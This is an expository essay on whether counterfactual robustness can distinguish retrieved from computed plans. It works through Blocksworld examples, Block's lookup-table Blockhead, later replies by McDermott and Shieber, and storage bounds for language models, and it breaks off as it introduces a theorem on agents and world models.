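# Counterfactual robustness as a test of whether a plan was retrieved or computed

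## Retrieved plans, computed plans and the proposed test

A taxi driver who has memorised a route and one who reads a map can give the same directions to the station, so a passenger can't tell from the directions which driver is which. If a road on the route closes, the map reader works out a detour. The other driver has no directions stored for that case, and either says nothing or repeats the old ones.

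Anything that produces plans, such as a rat in a maze, a chess player or a computer program, may retrieve a plan from storage or compute one for the case at hand. According to one proposal, behaviour can show which it did. A planner that computed its plan would also have produced a working plan had the situation been different. This property is called counterfactual robustness because it concerns what would have happened in other circumstances. A planner that retrieved its plan should lack this property, and so should fail when the situation is new, altered, or chosen by an adversary to make it fail.

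### A planning task, move by move

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that studies programs that find courses of action, define "plan" precisely. A planning task consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the conditions it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds, with each action's preconditions met when it is taken. A planning domain is the formal description of the objects, conditions and actions from which tasks are built.

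Blocksworld is the most common domain. It has a table, some blocks and one hand, which can hold one block at a time. There are only four actions. The hand can pick up a block from the table or unstack it from another block if the hand is empty and the block is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. It can put a held block down on the table or stack it on another clear block.

Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, illustrate the domain with a tower of three blocks. With letters in place of their numbers, A stands on the table, B on A, and C on B. The goal is to have A on B. Six moves do it:

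| Move | Why it is possible | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack C from B | C is clear and the hand is empty | C in the hand, B clear |
| 2. Put down C | C is in the hand | C on the table, hand empty |
| 3. Unstack B from A | B is clear and the hand is empty | B in the hand, A clear |
| 4. Put down B | B is in the hand | All three blocks on the table, hand empty |
| 5. Pick up A | A is clear and the hand is empty | A in the hand |
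| 6. Stack A on B | A is in the hand and B is clear | A on B, as the goal requires |

No shorter plan exists, because C has to leave B, B has to leave A and A has to go up, and each transfer takes two moves. In a second plan of the same length, the hand stacks B on C at move 4 instead of putting it on the table, since the goal doesn't specify what lies under B.

### Three ways to arrive at the same six moves

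A system retrieves a plan when it finds a stored answer to this case, or to one it treats as the same case. Here the store might hold an entry headed "C on B on A; wanted: A on B", followed by the six moves. The system matches the heading and prints the moves, without needing any information about what unstacking does to a block. It could also treat differently lettered towers as the same case if it relabeled the blocks as top, middle and bottom before consulting the store. One entry would then serve for all six ways of lettering the tower, and the plan would still be retrieved.

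A computed plan is one that the system works out from the present state, the available actions and the goal, without a stored answer to this case. The simplest method is search. From the starting tower, the only possible move is to unstack C. The hand can then put C on the table or return it to B, but returning it restores the starting state, so the search drops that move. Once C is on the table, the hand can pick it up again, which leads back to an earlier state, or unstack B. It can then put B on the table, on C or back on A. The branches that put B on the table and on C both reach the goal at the sixth move, and the search reports whichever it completes first. Tracing these branches requires a world model, which is information about what each action would lead to in each state. In Blocksworld, the list of preconditions and effects is enough.

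A compiled procedure is a short general rule, fixed in advance, that solves a whole class of cases without search. *Generalized Planning With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rivlin, Hazan and Karpas, 2020) gives a two-line example for Blocksworld: take every block down to the floor, then build the goal arrangement from the bottom up. Applied to the tower, the rule takes down C, takes down B, and puts A on B, which gives the six moves in the table. The same rule would work for three hundred blocks. Aichmüller and colleagues call this kind of rule a general policy. It contains no stored plan for this tower or any other, but it also never compares one action with another, so it needs its own name.

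The length of a plan can sometimes reveal that the rule was used. Suppose B already stands on C, A is beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A search for the shortest plan returns two moves, picking up A and stacking it on B. The rule needs six moves because it first takes B off C and then puts it back. Rivlin and colleagues accept the extra moves because finding the shortest plan in Blocksworld is in general NP-hard (no known method stays fast on all large cases), while their rule finds a plan quickly.

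Compiled procedures can also be narrower than this one. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a suite of planning tests for language models, includes a set of problems whose example plans all come from one fixed program. The program may contain loops and conditions, and it may solve many problems, but only those whose initial state and goal meet certain requirements.

### Blockhead

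Retrieval can draw on more than a handful of entries. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that carries on an hour's typed conversation entirely by looking up prepared responses. Other philosophers later named it Blockhead.

In the tree-searching version of the machine, programmers first list every sentence with which a person at the keyboard could begin. The list is enormous but finite, because a person can type only so much in an hour. The programmers write one sensible reply beneath each opening, then list beneath each reply everything the person might type next. They repeat these steps until the branches are long enough to fill the hour. Block suggests they might keep the character consistent by answering everything as his Aunt Bertha would. Once the tree is complete, the machine finds the branch that matches what the person types, prints the reply beneath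 it, and waits at that point in the tree for the next sentence.

Blockhead's programmers do all the thinking before the conversation starts. Block compares the machine with a two-way radio, which also produces sensible replies without being intelligent. Unlike the person at the other end of a radio, though, Blockhead's programmers write their replies without hearing the question first.

In a Blocksworld version of Block's conversational machine, the tree begins with every starting layout paired with every goal, and the programmers write a first move for each pair. Under each move they list every state that could follow, including those where a block slips or a bystander rearranges the table, and they write a next move for each state. The machine would recover by lookup from disturbances it had never undergone. Block used his conversational machine to argue that no pattern of behaviour, actual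 or potential, is sufficient for intelligence.

### The criterion

A case *c* consists of an initial state, the available actions and a goal. Let V(*c*) be the set of plans that work in *c*, and let S(*c*) be the plan that a system S produces there. S is counterfactually robust over a range of cases if S(*c′*) belongs to V(*c′*) for every solvable case *c′* in that range. Under the proposed criterion, a working plan that S produces in *c* counts as computed if S is robust over a range of cases that differ from *c*, and as retrieved if S fails in them.

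Anyone using this wording has to state the range, because every planner fails somewhere and a claim of robustness without a range has no definite meaning. The word "every" also needs care, because a system might fail in only one case out of ten thousand. A random sample would probably miss that case, but an adversary who has studied the system will look for it, which is why the proposal mentions adversaries as well as novelty.

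*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a closely related criterion, roughly defining an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. The definition is meant to separate agents from other things, and it covers changes in the consequences of actions. The criterion for plans also covers changes in the starting state and goal.

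A tester can't directly observe what a system would have done, so they present altered cases and infer it from the responses. This works fairly well with a computer program, because the tester can restart it from the same condition for each case. With an animal or a person, experience of the first case can affect the response to the second.

The alterations fall under two headings, and a retriever should fail differently under each.

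A form-only change alters names or wording but leaves the problem and its valid plans the same. For example, blocks A, B and C might become k7, m2 and x9, and "unstack" might become a nonsense word with the same preconditions and effects. Valmeekam and colleagues provide versions of their domains that replace the names of objects, conditions and actions with misleading words or random strings. They point out that the original and disguised versions are identical for a standard planner. The plan should therefore be the same apart from the names. If *r* is the renaming, S(*r*(*c*)) should equal *r*(S(*c*)).

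Requiring the plans to match exactly is slightly too strict, because the three-block task has two shortest plans, and a search that breaks ties alphabetically could switch from one to the other when the letters change. Checking that the new plan is valid avoids this problem.

If a retriever fails when only the form of a problem changes, the likely reason is that it finds no match. Its entry for the tower is stored under the old vocabulary, which doesn't match the new description. How much the description must change to cause this failure depends on what the system treats as the same case. The retriever that relabels blocks by position would be unaffected by new letters but could still fail if the actions had new names.

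A **task change** alters the rules, the goal, the layout or the size of the problem so that the old plan is wrong or insufficient. In the notation above, S(*c*) is not in V(*c′*), so the system should produce a different plan that is.

Suppose the table has room for only two blocks. The old plan fails at move 4, when B is in the hand and A and C are on the table. A search that includes the new limit in its preconditions can't put B on the table, so it stacks B on C, picks up A and stacks it on B. The two-line rule fails at the same move as the old plan because it starts by putting every block on the table. Without the limit, the search and the two-line rule had produced identical plans.

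An old plan can also run to completion and still miss the goal. If the task asks for B on C instead of A on B, all six moves remain possible, but they leave B on the table with A on top of it. The correct plan takes four moves: unstack C, put it down, unstack B, and stack B on C.

Changes can also come in the middle of a plan. In one PlanBench test, the plan runs until a block is in the hand, then that block is unexpectedly moved onto another clear block, leaving the hand empty. If this happens after move 3 of the original task, when B is in the hand, and B lands on C, the old plan's next move, "put down B", is impossible. The task can now be finished in two moves: pick up A and stack it on B.

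When a task is altered, a system that retrieves plans should return the old plan, because the new task still resembles the stored one closely enough to match and the matching ignores the detail that makes the old plan wrong. Returning the old plan is stronger evidence of retrieval than failure alone. A system that computes plans by a weak search may also fail if it runs out of time, but it is not especially likely to produce the old plan.

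Some alterations fit neither category. Valmeekam and colleagues sometimes drop part of a goal that an earlier example stated in full. The new problem is technically different, but the old plan still solves it, so returning that plan is not a mistake. A system that retrieves plans and one that searches for them are equally likely to answer such a trial correctly.

### Why language models raise the question

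A language model is a program that has learned to predict how a text continues. It learns from a very large body of text that includes many written plans, such as recipes, itineraries, repair manuals and instructions for moving house. A model asked for a plan to move house writes a fluent one, but the fluency is weak evidence of whether the model retrieved or computed the plan, because so many people have already written one down. Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench in response to this problem. They noted that most claims about planning by language models rested on common-sense tasks, where it is hard to tell planning from retrieval.

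Moving to an artificial puzzle reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it. Slaney and Thiébaux observe in *Blocks World* that Blocksworld has been the planning literature's favourite example since the 1960s, so a model may well have seen its standard problems along with their solutions. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generate fresh tasks to lower that risk, and also run them with all the names replaced by random strings. Fresh tasks rule out a stored answer to the exact case, but a model could still solve them with the two-line rule, which it could also have picked up from text and which works equally well on old and fresh Blocksworld tasks.

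Whether a model retrieves or computes its plans affects how far its competence extends beyond its training. If it only retrieves them, it can pursue a goal where it has stored something close enough, and it should struggle elsewhere. If it computes them, it could pursue the goal in settings that no training text describes, provided it has a usable world model of the setting and enough capacity to work through the possibilities. Such settings are usually called out-of-distribution, which means they differ from the training cases in some respect that has to be specified. A Blocksworld task with familiar names and four hundred blocks may be out-of-distribution in size, while a task with three blocks and nonsense names is out-of-distribution in vocabulary. A system could easily cope with one of these and not the other.

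## Whether counterfactual robustness can define the difference

Counterfactual robustness might define a computed plan, or it might only be evidence for one. A definition has to hold for every possible planner, including ones nobody could build, and this definition fails for Blockhead, Block's lookup machine.

Block designed the machine to refute behaviourism, the view that having a mind consists in behaving, or being ready to behave, in certain ways. The obvious behaviourist definitions of intelligence are easy to refute without the machine, because a crude program can fool a gullible judge and an intelligent person may be paralysed or play dumb. So he first repairs the definition by making intelligence the capacity to give sensible replies to a series of remarks, whatever they may be. The word "capacity" covers people who can't or won't answer. The phrase "whatever they may be" requires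 counterfactual robustness, because the system must also be able to answer remarks that nobody ever makes.

### The argument from a complete table

The case against the repaired definition has four premises and two conclusions:

1. According to the definition, any system with this capacity is intelligent.
2. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so programmers could in principle store a sensible reply for every point in each of them.
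3. A machine that looks up these replies has the capacity.
4. The machine isn't intelligent, since all it does is look things up.
5. Therefore the capacity is not sufficient for intelligence.
6. Therefore whether behaviour is intelligent depends in part on the processing that produces it.

Block calls the last claim psychologism. In its full form, it implies that two systems could be alike in everything they do and everything they would have done (their "counterfactual behavioral properties") even though only one of them is intelligent. He accepts that Martians who process information quite differently from humans could be intelligent too. He doesn't offer a theory of the right kind of processing, but he points out that one could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better definition.

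Of the premises, people dispute the fourth, because it rests on a judgment about what deserves to be called intelligent. The argument is easier to make for plans, because a Blockhead for Blocksworld retrieves its plans by definition. By stipulation, its programmers have covered every case in the range, so it passes every test in that range, including tests from an adversary who has studied it. Its plans therefore count as computed under the criterion, although the machine retrieves all of them.

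For a small range, the machine could actually be built. Three lettered blocks can stand on a table in thirteen arrangements. Pairing each starting arrangement with each final one gives 169 entries, few enough for a person to write out. A lookup table with these entries would pass any test limited to three blocks, the usual four actions, and goals that specify the whole arrangement.

The definition also fails if the test covers action in the world instead of typed conversation. Block imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many sequences of such pictures fit into a given time, so programmers could in principle list them and specify a movement for each.

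### Good moves from somebody else

One objection is that all this merely changes the meaning of "intelligent", a word people normally apply based on behaviour. Block answers with a chess story that he had been assured was true. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking black against the first and white against the second. He waits for the first grandmaster's opening move and plays it against the second. He then plays the second grandmaster's reply against the first, and continues this way until the games end. Anyone who learns of the trick stops admiring Jones's chess without changing what they mean by "intelligent".

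Jones's play is very robust. If either grandmaster tries an obscure opening or sets a trap, Jones will reply with a strong move. Jones isn't a Blockhead, because he has no store of moves. The grandmaster at the other board works out each reply during the game. Robust behaviour can therefore depend on computation done elsewhere, as with Jones, or earlier, as with Blockhead's programmers. A tester who sees only the replies can't tell where or when the computation happened.

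### Size, length and explosion

The most natural objection to Blockhead is that it couldn't exist, since even an hour's conversation would need more stored strings than the universe has particles. Block replies that it only has to be logically possible. Behaviourists were defining what intelligence is, and a single coherent counterexample refutes a definition, however impractical it would be to build. This reply is sound, but someone who uses robustness only as evidence about machines that do exist can still set Blockhead aside because it couldn't be one of them.

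Another objection is that the test has a fixed length. A table made for an hour's conversation runs out after an hour, so a judge who could go on indefinitely would expose it. But people die, so nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years either. The objector can answer that death and forgetting are interferences, and that human language mechanisms could carry on forever if they had unlimited memory. Block happily agrees, because this answer appeals to mechanisms and memory, which are internal to the speaker.

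The same applies to planning. A search program that runs out of memory on a tall tower can often solve it with more memory and time, whereas extra memory doesn't help a lookup table until someone adds entries. A tester could check for this difference in a computer by installing more memory, but that would change the planner rather than give it a new case to solve.

The third objection comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, who held that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search. If each step multiplies the possibilities by ten, ten steps multiply them by ten billion. Someone could add to the definition that a system must produce its sensible replies without such an explosion. Block replies that this concedes his point, since the added condition is about internal processing. He then asks whether "averting" the explosion means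 avoiding it altogether or postponing it for long enough. Some version of his machine might qualify if postponing is enough, but if the system must avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because human thinking may also succeed only by keeping problems short.

Both readings give the wrong result in Blocksworld. If a planner only has to postpone the combinatorial explosion, the 169-entry table counts as computing its plans, because it does so as long as there are only three blocks. If a planner has to avoid the explosion altogether, a program that searches for shortest plans fails, because finding them is NP-hard, while the two-line rule passes even though it doesn't search.

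Block also calls the added condition ad hoc and suggests that other counterexamples would meet it. His own is a computer that simulates a person by calculating the path of every particle in their body. The amount of calculation doesn't grow exponentially as the conversation goes on, and he thinks one could argue that such a machine isn't intelligent, though he admits he hasn't completed the argument. It is a weak example of planning without computing a plan, because if the simulated person works out a route, the calculation seems to include working it out.

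### Whether the table might be intelligent after all

Almost everyone who hears about Blockhead agrees that it has no intelligence, but McDermott (2013) thinks they agree too quickly. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* sets three ground rules for reasoning about Blockhead.

Under his first rule, the table must be exhaustive. Block had speculated that a simpler machine might be enough, perhaps one with an 850-word vocabulary, a few conversational trees and some tricks from ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. McDermott objects that such tricks are ordinary programming. Suppose the judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. An exhaustive table needs separate branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A programmer will want to store the name in one slot and merge the branches,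 but then the machine is no longer a pure table. The Blocksworld retriever that relabels its blocks as top, middle and bottom also departs slightly from a pure table in this way.

The second rule forbids making the table by acting out all the conversations. McDermott starts with an actor in the next room who answers the judge live, which is plainly cheating. If a crowd replaces the actor and records answers to every possible next remark, one turn ahead of the judge, the judge is still talking to actors, with a short delay. The crowd can then work two turns ahead, then three, until they have recorded the whole hour in advance. McDermott sees no point in this series at which the cheating stops. A table made this way only transmits what other minds have thought.

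His third rule is to leave open the possibility that a computer program could model a human mind, except perhaps for conscious experience. Without that possibility no program could be intelligent, and the table would add nothing to the debate.

McDermott then shows how to make the table without actors. He starts from a program that models Block's Aunt Bertha. It reads a remark, works out a reply from its record of her life and the conversation, updates the record and waits for the next remark. Because the judge can type only finitely many remarks, a compiler (a program that rewrites other programs) can give each one its own branch. Inside a branch the remark is fixed, so the compiler can do the processing in advance and keep only the reply and the updated record. It repeats this for each later remark until it has covered the whole hour of conversation. The final program no longer contains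 the record, only a gigantic list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, print that".

That list is Blockhead's table. Each rewriting step preserves the program's behaviour, and compilers routinely use milder versions of such steps to make programs faster. McDermott finds no step at which the intelligence plausibly disappeared. He claims only that nobody can dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table is intelligent, because it could be a rewritten version of an intelligent program.

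This is a serious challenge to the fourth premise, but a weaker one to the criterion about plans. The same rewriting turns a Blocksworld search program into the 169-entry table, and here we can identify what it removes. The original program traces possible moves when it receives a task, whereas the compiler did all the tracing for the finished table. The table therefore retrieves its plans, whether or not it is intelligent. The rewriting does blur the boundary between retrieval and computation, since a half-finished version could look up the first three moves and search for the rest.

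### Language models and Blockhead

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, propose treating "it is only a Blockhead" as a null hypothesis about existing systems, an assumption that researchers keep until they have evidence to reject it. They take this possibility seriously because GPT-4, the leading language model when they wrote, probably learned from trillions of words and word fragments, including dialogues by hundreds of millions of people. Earlier experiments had also shown that neural networks can memorise huge sets of examples with random labels, where there is no rule to discover. Psychologists who study animals similarly try to rule out reflexes and simple conditioning before they credit an animal with anything more complicated.

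Millière and Buckner think the evidence on language models of that generation is enough to reject it, because the models could blend patterns from their training into new outputs. In one of their examples, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the program for a text game about an everyday task and asked it to write a game about a different task. The new game ran in 28 per cent of cases, and in 57 per cent when the model could see the error messages and correct itself. Millière and Buckner regard this as only very tentative evidence that the model had information about how objects in the game interact.

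The second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cautions that a record of inputs and outputs is not enough to establish the mechanism that connects them. Psychologists who test whether children can follow another person's false beliefs rely on background assumptions about how children solve such problems. A language model might solve them differently, so even a good score on difficult new variants wouldn't mean the same thing. This is right if the aim is to identify a single mechanism from behaviour alone. But behaviour can still rule out some mechanisms, which is all that testing a null hypothesis requires.

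### Changing the inside instead of the case

All the tests so far change the task. One can also ask what a planner would do if something inside it were different, and some philosophers think every account of computation must address that question.

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) responds to Hilary Putnam's argument that any ordinary physical object runs every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of program made up of a list of states and rules for moving between them. A rock, for example, passes through a series of physical conditions over five minutes. If we pair the first condition with the program's first state, the second with its second state, and so on, the rock appears to have run the program.

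This pairing is inadequate because it describes only what did happen. For Chalmers, a system runs a program only if it would also have moved to the state the program's rules prescribe had it been in a different state or received a different input. A rock doesn't meet this condition. He also favours programs whose states have several interacting parts, because a physical system must meet much stricter conditions to run them.

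A search program and a lookup table that answer every original question equally well can still be told apart by changing their internal parts. Suppose a tester changes one precondition in the search program so that the Blocksworld table has room for only two blocks. The program then finds another route, where one exists, for every plan that used to put three blocks on the table. The 169-entry lookup table contains no single fact about room on the table that the tester could change, so the tester would have to rewrite the affected plans one at a time.

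Tim Maudlin had already objected to this use of counterfactuals in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989). He imagined a simple device that goes through the steps of one particular run of a program and can do nothing else. He then imagined adding machinery that would take over if the input were different. This machinery never moves during the actual run, yet adding it makes the device satisfy the counterfactual condition. If running the right program were what made a device conscious, these idle parts would determine whether it was conscious. Maudlin found this unacceptable because he thought that consciousness at a given time must depend on what is physically happening at that time. In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Bishop made a related argument against Chalmers, that over a limited period every open physical system at least reproduces the sequence of states a program passes through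 in a single run.

A defender of the counterfactual condition can reply that what a system can do often depends on physical parts that are idle. Whether a bridge could carry a lorry, for example, depends on girders that no lorry has yet loaded. Which program a device runs could likewise depend on idle parts, even if consciousness doesn't. This reply is fairly convincing for plans, since Maudlin's argument relies on an assumption about consciousness that has no bearing on how a planner arrived at a six-move plan.

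But his example raises another difficulty for the definition. A machine with an idle search program attached to a table could look up familiar cases and search only when it finds no entry. Many chess programs work this way, using a stored book of openings and searching once the game leaves the book. Such a machine is robust over both familiar and new cases, yet it still retrieves its plan whenever the case is familiar. Robustness is a property of the whole system, but whether a plan was retrieved or computed depends on how the system produced that particular plan.

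### What a tester can still infer

A tester can still use robustness as evidence despite these counterexamples. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. Probably the tutor reuses questions and the student has memorised the answers. The paper applies the same reasoning to language models. A model with some ability should succeed at any task for which that ability is enough. If it fails at one, we should be less confident that the ability explains its earlier successes.

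Failure on a changed task should only lower confidence that the plan was computed, because failures can have other causes. Language models have had trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry". They receive text in chunks, which for this word might be "str", "aw" and "berry", and have no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem with perception rather than thought. A planner that searches can likewise fail a changed task because it misread the description.

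Consistent success can also rule out a complete lookup table, provided that the machine can store far fewer plans than the range requires and the tester draws cases from that range unpredictably. A Blockhead with unlimited storage is logically possible, but that doesn't make it a better explanation of what this machine did. The machine may still be searching, applying a compiled procedure such as the two-line rule, or getting help from elsewhere, as Jones did. Reducing the room on the table would expose the two-line rule, and cutting off communication would expose outside help. To rule out a lookup table, the tester needs to estimate how many plans the machine could store and how many different plans the range requires.

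## How many plans can be stored, and what robust behaviour implies

Block estimated that Blockhead would have to store about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings to get through an hour's test. That is the number of possible sequences of 100 sentences if there are 10¹⁵ sensible choices for each sentence. The size was not a problem for his argument, which needed only a logically possible machine, but it matters to anyone testing a real one.

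### Half a minute of conversation

A tester sees only a sample of the possible conversations, so a machine could do well in a hundred of them with only a hundred stored conversations, provided they are the right ones. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) uses a dartboard to explain how a sample can still be evidence about the whole. Someone throws darts at random at a board that is black except for one red region. If three out of four darts land in the red, the region could still be small, but if 75 out of 100 do, it very probably covers more than half the board.

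For conversations, the board is the set of all possible series of remarks, and the red region contains those the machine would answer sensibly. Shieber suggests crediting a machine with a general capacity if the red region covers at least half the board, and passing the machine if it answers three quarters of a random sample sensibly. A machine without the capacity then has a probability below e^(−*k*/16) of passing a test of *k* conversations. This bound is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand.

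A machine that looks up its replies must therefore have stored answers to about half of all the remarks a judge could make, including those no judge ever made. Storing only the tested conversations takes space proportional to their length, but the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with length.

Shieber took this reasoning from interactive proofs, a computer science method in which someone who can't check a claim directly asks the person making it random questions and accepts a tiny chance of error. The method works only if the questions are random and secret. If a judge keeps to topics that the programmers have prepared, the conversation looks impressive to onlookers but is no evidence of the machine's general capacity. The same is true of planning problems that a system's makers have seen in advance.

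*There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) calculates how long a conversation must be before no store could hold the answers, using assumptions that strongly favour the machine. The store fills a sphere 13.8 billion light years across, a rough figure for the universe based on its age. It holds one bit in every Planck volume, a cube with sides of about 10⁻³⁵ metres, for a total of roughly 10¹⁸⁴ bits. Nothing smaller than a Planck volume could hold a bit without collapsing into a black hole. The judge speaks 200 words a minute, and each word carries five bits of information, which makes 16.7 bits a second. After *t* seconds the judge could have said any of about 2^(16.7*t*) things, and the machine needs at least one bit for each, so it runs out of room after 37 seconds.

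Most of that store would be useless, because a reply on the far side of the universe would take billions of years to arrive. If every reply has to reach the judge before the test ends, the limit falls to 27 seconds. Shieber tried several other stores:

| Store | Longest test |
|---|---|
| A universe ten times as old, ignoring travel time | 37.2 seconds |
| The universe, ignoring travel time | 36.6 seconds |
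| The largest store whose replies arrive before the test ends | 27.1 seconds |
| A sphere with a radius of one light second | 26.2 seconds |
| A sphere the size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| A sphere with a radius of one mile | 23.1 seconds |
| The same sphere, with a terabit in each cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The size of the store matters little because doubling it covers only one more bit of conversation, or 0.06 seconds of speech. Even if the estimate for the universe were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, a conversation of about 800 words would be enough.

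Block anticipated an argument from physics by suggesting that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, so the tapes could fit into a space the size of a human head. Shieber replies that, according to work in quantum gravity, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides. This limit also reduces the longest test to about 18 seconds.

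The table would need to store timing as well as words. McDermott points out that a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a judge would soon notice a machine that answered both at the same speed. Each reply in the table therefore needs a time for printing each character. A planner that searches also tends to take longer on harder problems, and a table of plans could imitate this only by storing the delays.

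Shieber concludes that the memorising machine is no objection to the Turing Test as a sufficient condition for intelligence. His conclusion goes too far if the condition is meant as a definition, since he had granted in 2007 that the machine is conceivable, but it holds up well as a claim about evidence. Savova and Peshkin, in *Is the Turing Test Good Enough?*, likewise claim that nobody could construct Block's table and that a suitably designed test would expose a machine that used one.

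The calculation assumes that the machine stores every conversation separately. A machine that merged some of its branches would need far less room, but it would no longer be a pure table.

### The shortest possible table

The same reasoning works for smaller machines if the tester knows how large they are. A program that computes a function has a fixed length no matter how many inputs the tester tries, but a lookup table needs an entry for each one, so with enough inputs it would be longer than the program in the machine.

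To find that point, we need the length of the shortest table. Suppose a table contains *m* entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, and the *i*-th distinct string appears *nᵢ* times. A programmer can save space by replacing each string with a code of *lᵢ* bits, which makes the table Σ*nᵢlᵢ* bits long. The codes can't all be short, because a program can tell where one code ends and the next begins only if the sum of 2^(−*lᵢ*) over all the codes is at most 1 (the Kraft–McMillan inequality).

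The table is shortest when the sum equals 1 and each 2^(−*lᵢ*) is proportional to *nᵢ*, so that common strings get short codes. Since the *nᵢ* add up to *m*, each 2^(−*lᵢ*) must be *nᵢ*/*m*, and the best code length is *lᵢ* = log₂(*m*/*nᵢ*). With *pᵢ* for the proportion *nᵢ*/*m*, the total length is

Σ*nᵢ* log₂(*m*/*nᵢ*) = *m* Σ*pᵢ* log₂(1/*pᵢ*) = *m*H(P).

H(P) is the entropy of the table, the average number of bits it takes to identify one of its entries.

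If a driver has memorised the first turn towards four destinations, and the turn is always "left", the table has eight entries, four destinations and four turns. Each destination appears once and needs log₂ 8 = 3 bits, while "left" appears four times and needs log₂(8/4) = 1 bit each time. The table therefore takes 4 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 16 bits, an average of two per entry. The full program would be longer, because it also has to search the table and translate the codes back into strings.

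Suppose a machine contains a program of a million bits and appears to add a thousand zeros to any string it receives. If the tester chooses inputs so that no string appears twice, a table with *m* entries needs log₂ *m* bits per entry, or *m* log₂ *m* bits in total. The total reaches a million when *m* is about 62,700, or about 31,400 inputs and as many outputs. If the machine answers more inputs than this correctly, it can't be using such a table. It may still be computing a different function from the one the tester had in mind, as long as the two functions agree on the inputs tested.

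This bound assumes that the table stores a code for every input as well as every output. A programmer who can arrange the inputs in a known order, such as 1, 2, 3, doesn't need to store them, because a row's position identifies its input. The tester would then need twice as many inputs to rule out the table.

Thirty thousand tests are necessary only if the table might contain exactly the inputs the tester will try. If the tester draws inputs at random from a much larger range after the program is finished, most draws will miss any table that fits in the machine, so a few tests are enough.

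### Ten blocks

Blocksworld has a large enough range of tasks for this. The number of ways to arrange *n* lettered blocks in *k* towers is *n*!/*k*! times the number of ways to choose *k* − 1 items from *n* − 1. Summing over *k* from 1 to *n* gives 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 arrangements for three blocks and 58,941,091 for ten. Pairing each starting arrangement with each goal gives 169 tasks for three blocks and about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ for ten.

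The other number needed is how much a language model can memorise. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and estimated that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Their models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters. If the estimate also holds for a model with a trillion parameters, which is an extrapolation, that model could store about 3.6 × 10¹² bits.

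Even if the model stored nothing but Blocksworld plans and fitted each one into a single bit, its table would cover only about 0.1 per cent of the ten-block tasks. If the tester draws ten tasks at random and the model fails whenever it has no entry, the chance that it solves all ten is about 0.001¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. The result doesn't depend much on the estimate by Morris and colleagues. If the model kept each parameter as a 16-bit number and used every bit for plans, the table would cover about 0.5 per cent of the tasks, and the chance would still be less than 10⁻²³.

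However, a retriever that relabels the blocks by position needs to store far fewer plans. Ten letters can be assigned to ten blocks in 3,628,800 ways, so relabelling reduces the 3.5 × 10¹⁵ tasks to about 960 million. The trillion-parameter model would have some 3,700 bits available for each. A plan needs fewer than 140 bits, since no block has to move more than twice, which limits the plan to 20 moves, and each move can be specified in fewer than seven bits. The complete table would take up less than 4 per cent of the model's memory.

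Ten random successes with ten blocks therefore rule out a plain table but not one that ignores lettering. The tester can fix this by using fifteen blocks, which leaves about 3.3 × 10¹⁵ tasks even after relabelling and brings the odds back to roughly what they were for the plain table. In either case, the tester has to decide which tasks the suspected retriever treats as the same before counting the entries it needs.

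Counting the tasks can rule out a table of cases, but it cannot show whether the system searches or follows a compiled procedure. The two-line rule for Blocksworld solves all 3.5 × 10¹⁵ tasks with almost no storage, so adding blocks will not rule it out.

Ignoring the lettering is a first step from the table towards the rule. Each regularity that a programmer exploits makes the table shorter, and someone who exploited all of them would end up with something like the two-line rule. McDermott describes a proposal from the late 1990s by Dowe and Hajek to build this kind of economy into the Turing Test by requiring the machine to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress its information about the world. This requirement would exclude Blockhead, but a planner that follows the two-line rule would satisfy it more easily than one that searches.

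### What an agent's choices give away

Counting how many plans a system can store can rule out some explanations of how it plans. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved theorems about what a robust system must have, starting from its competence and assuming nothing about how it is built.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether an agent needs a world model. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that agents could behave intelligently by reacting to it without building an internal picture of it. Others think that an agent needs a world model to pursue goals flexibly. Richens, Abel and colleagues responded to this disagreement in *General agents contain world models* (2025) by proving a version of the second view.

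Their theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, which the agent can fully observe. The agent can choose between at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. Each action in each state leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. They define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities, and write P for the true probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.

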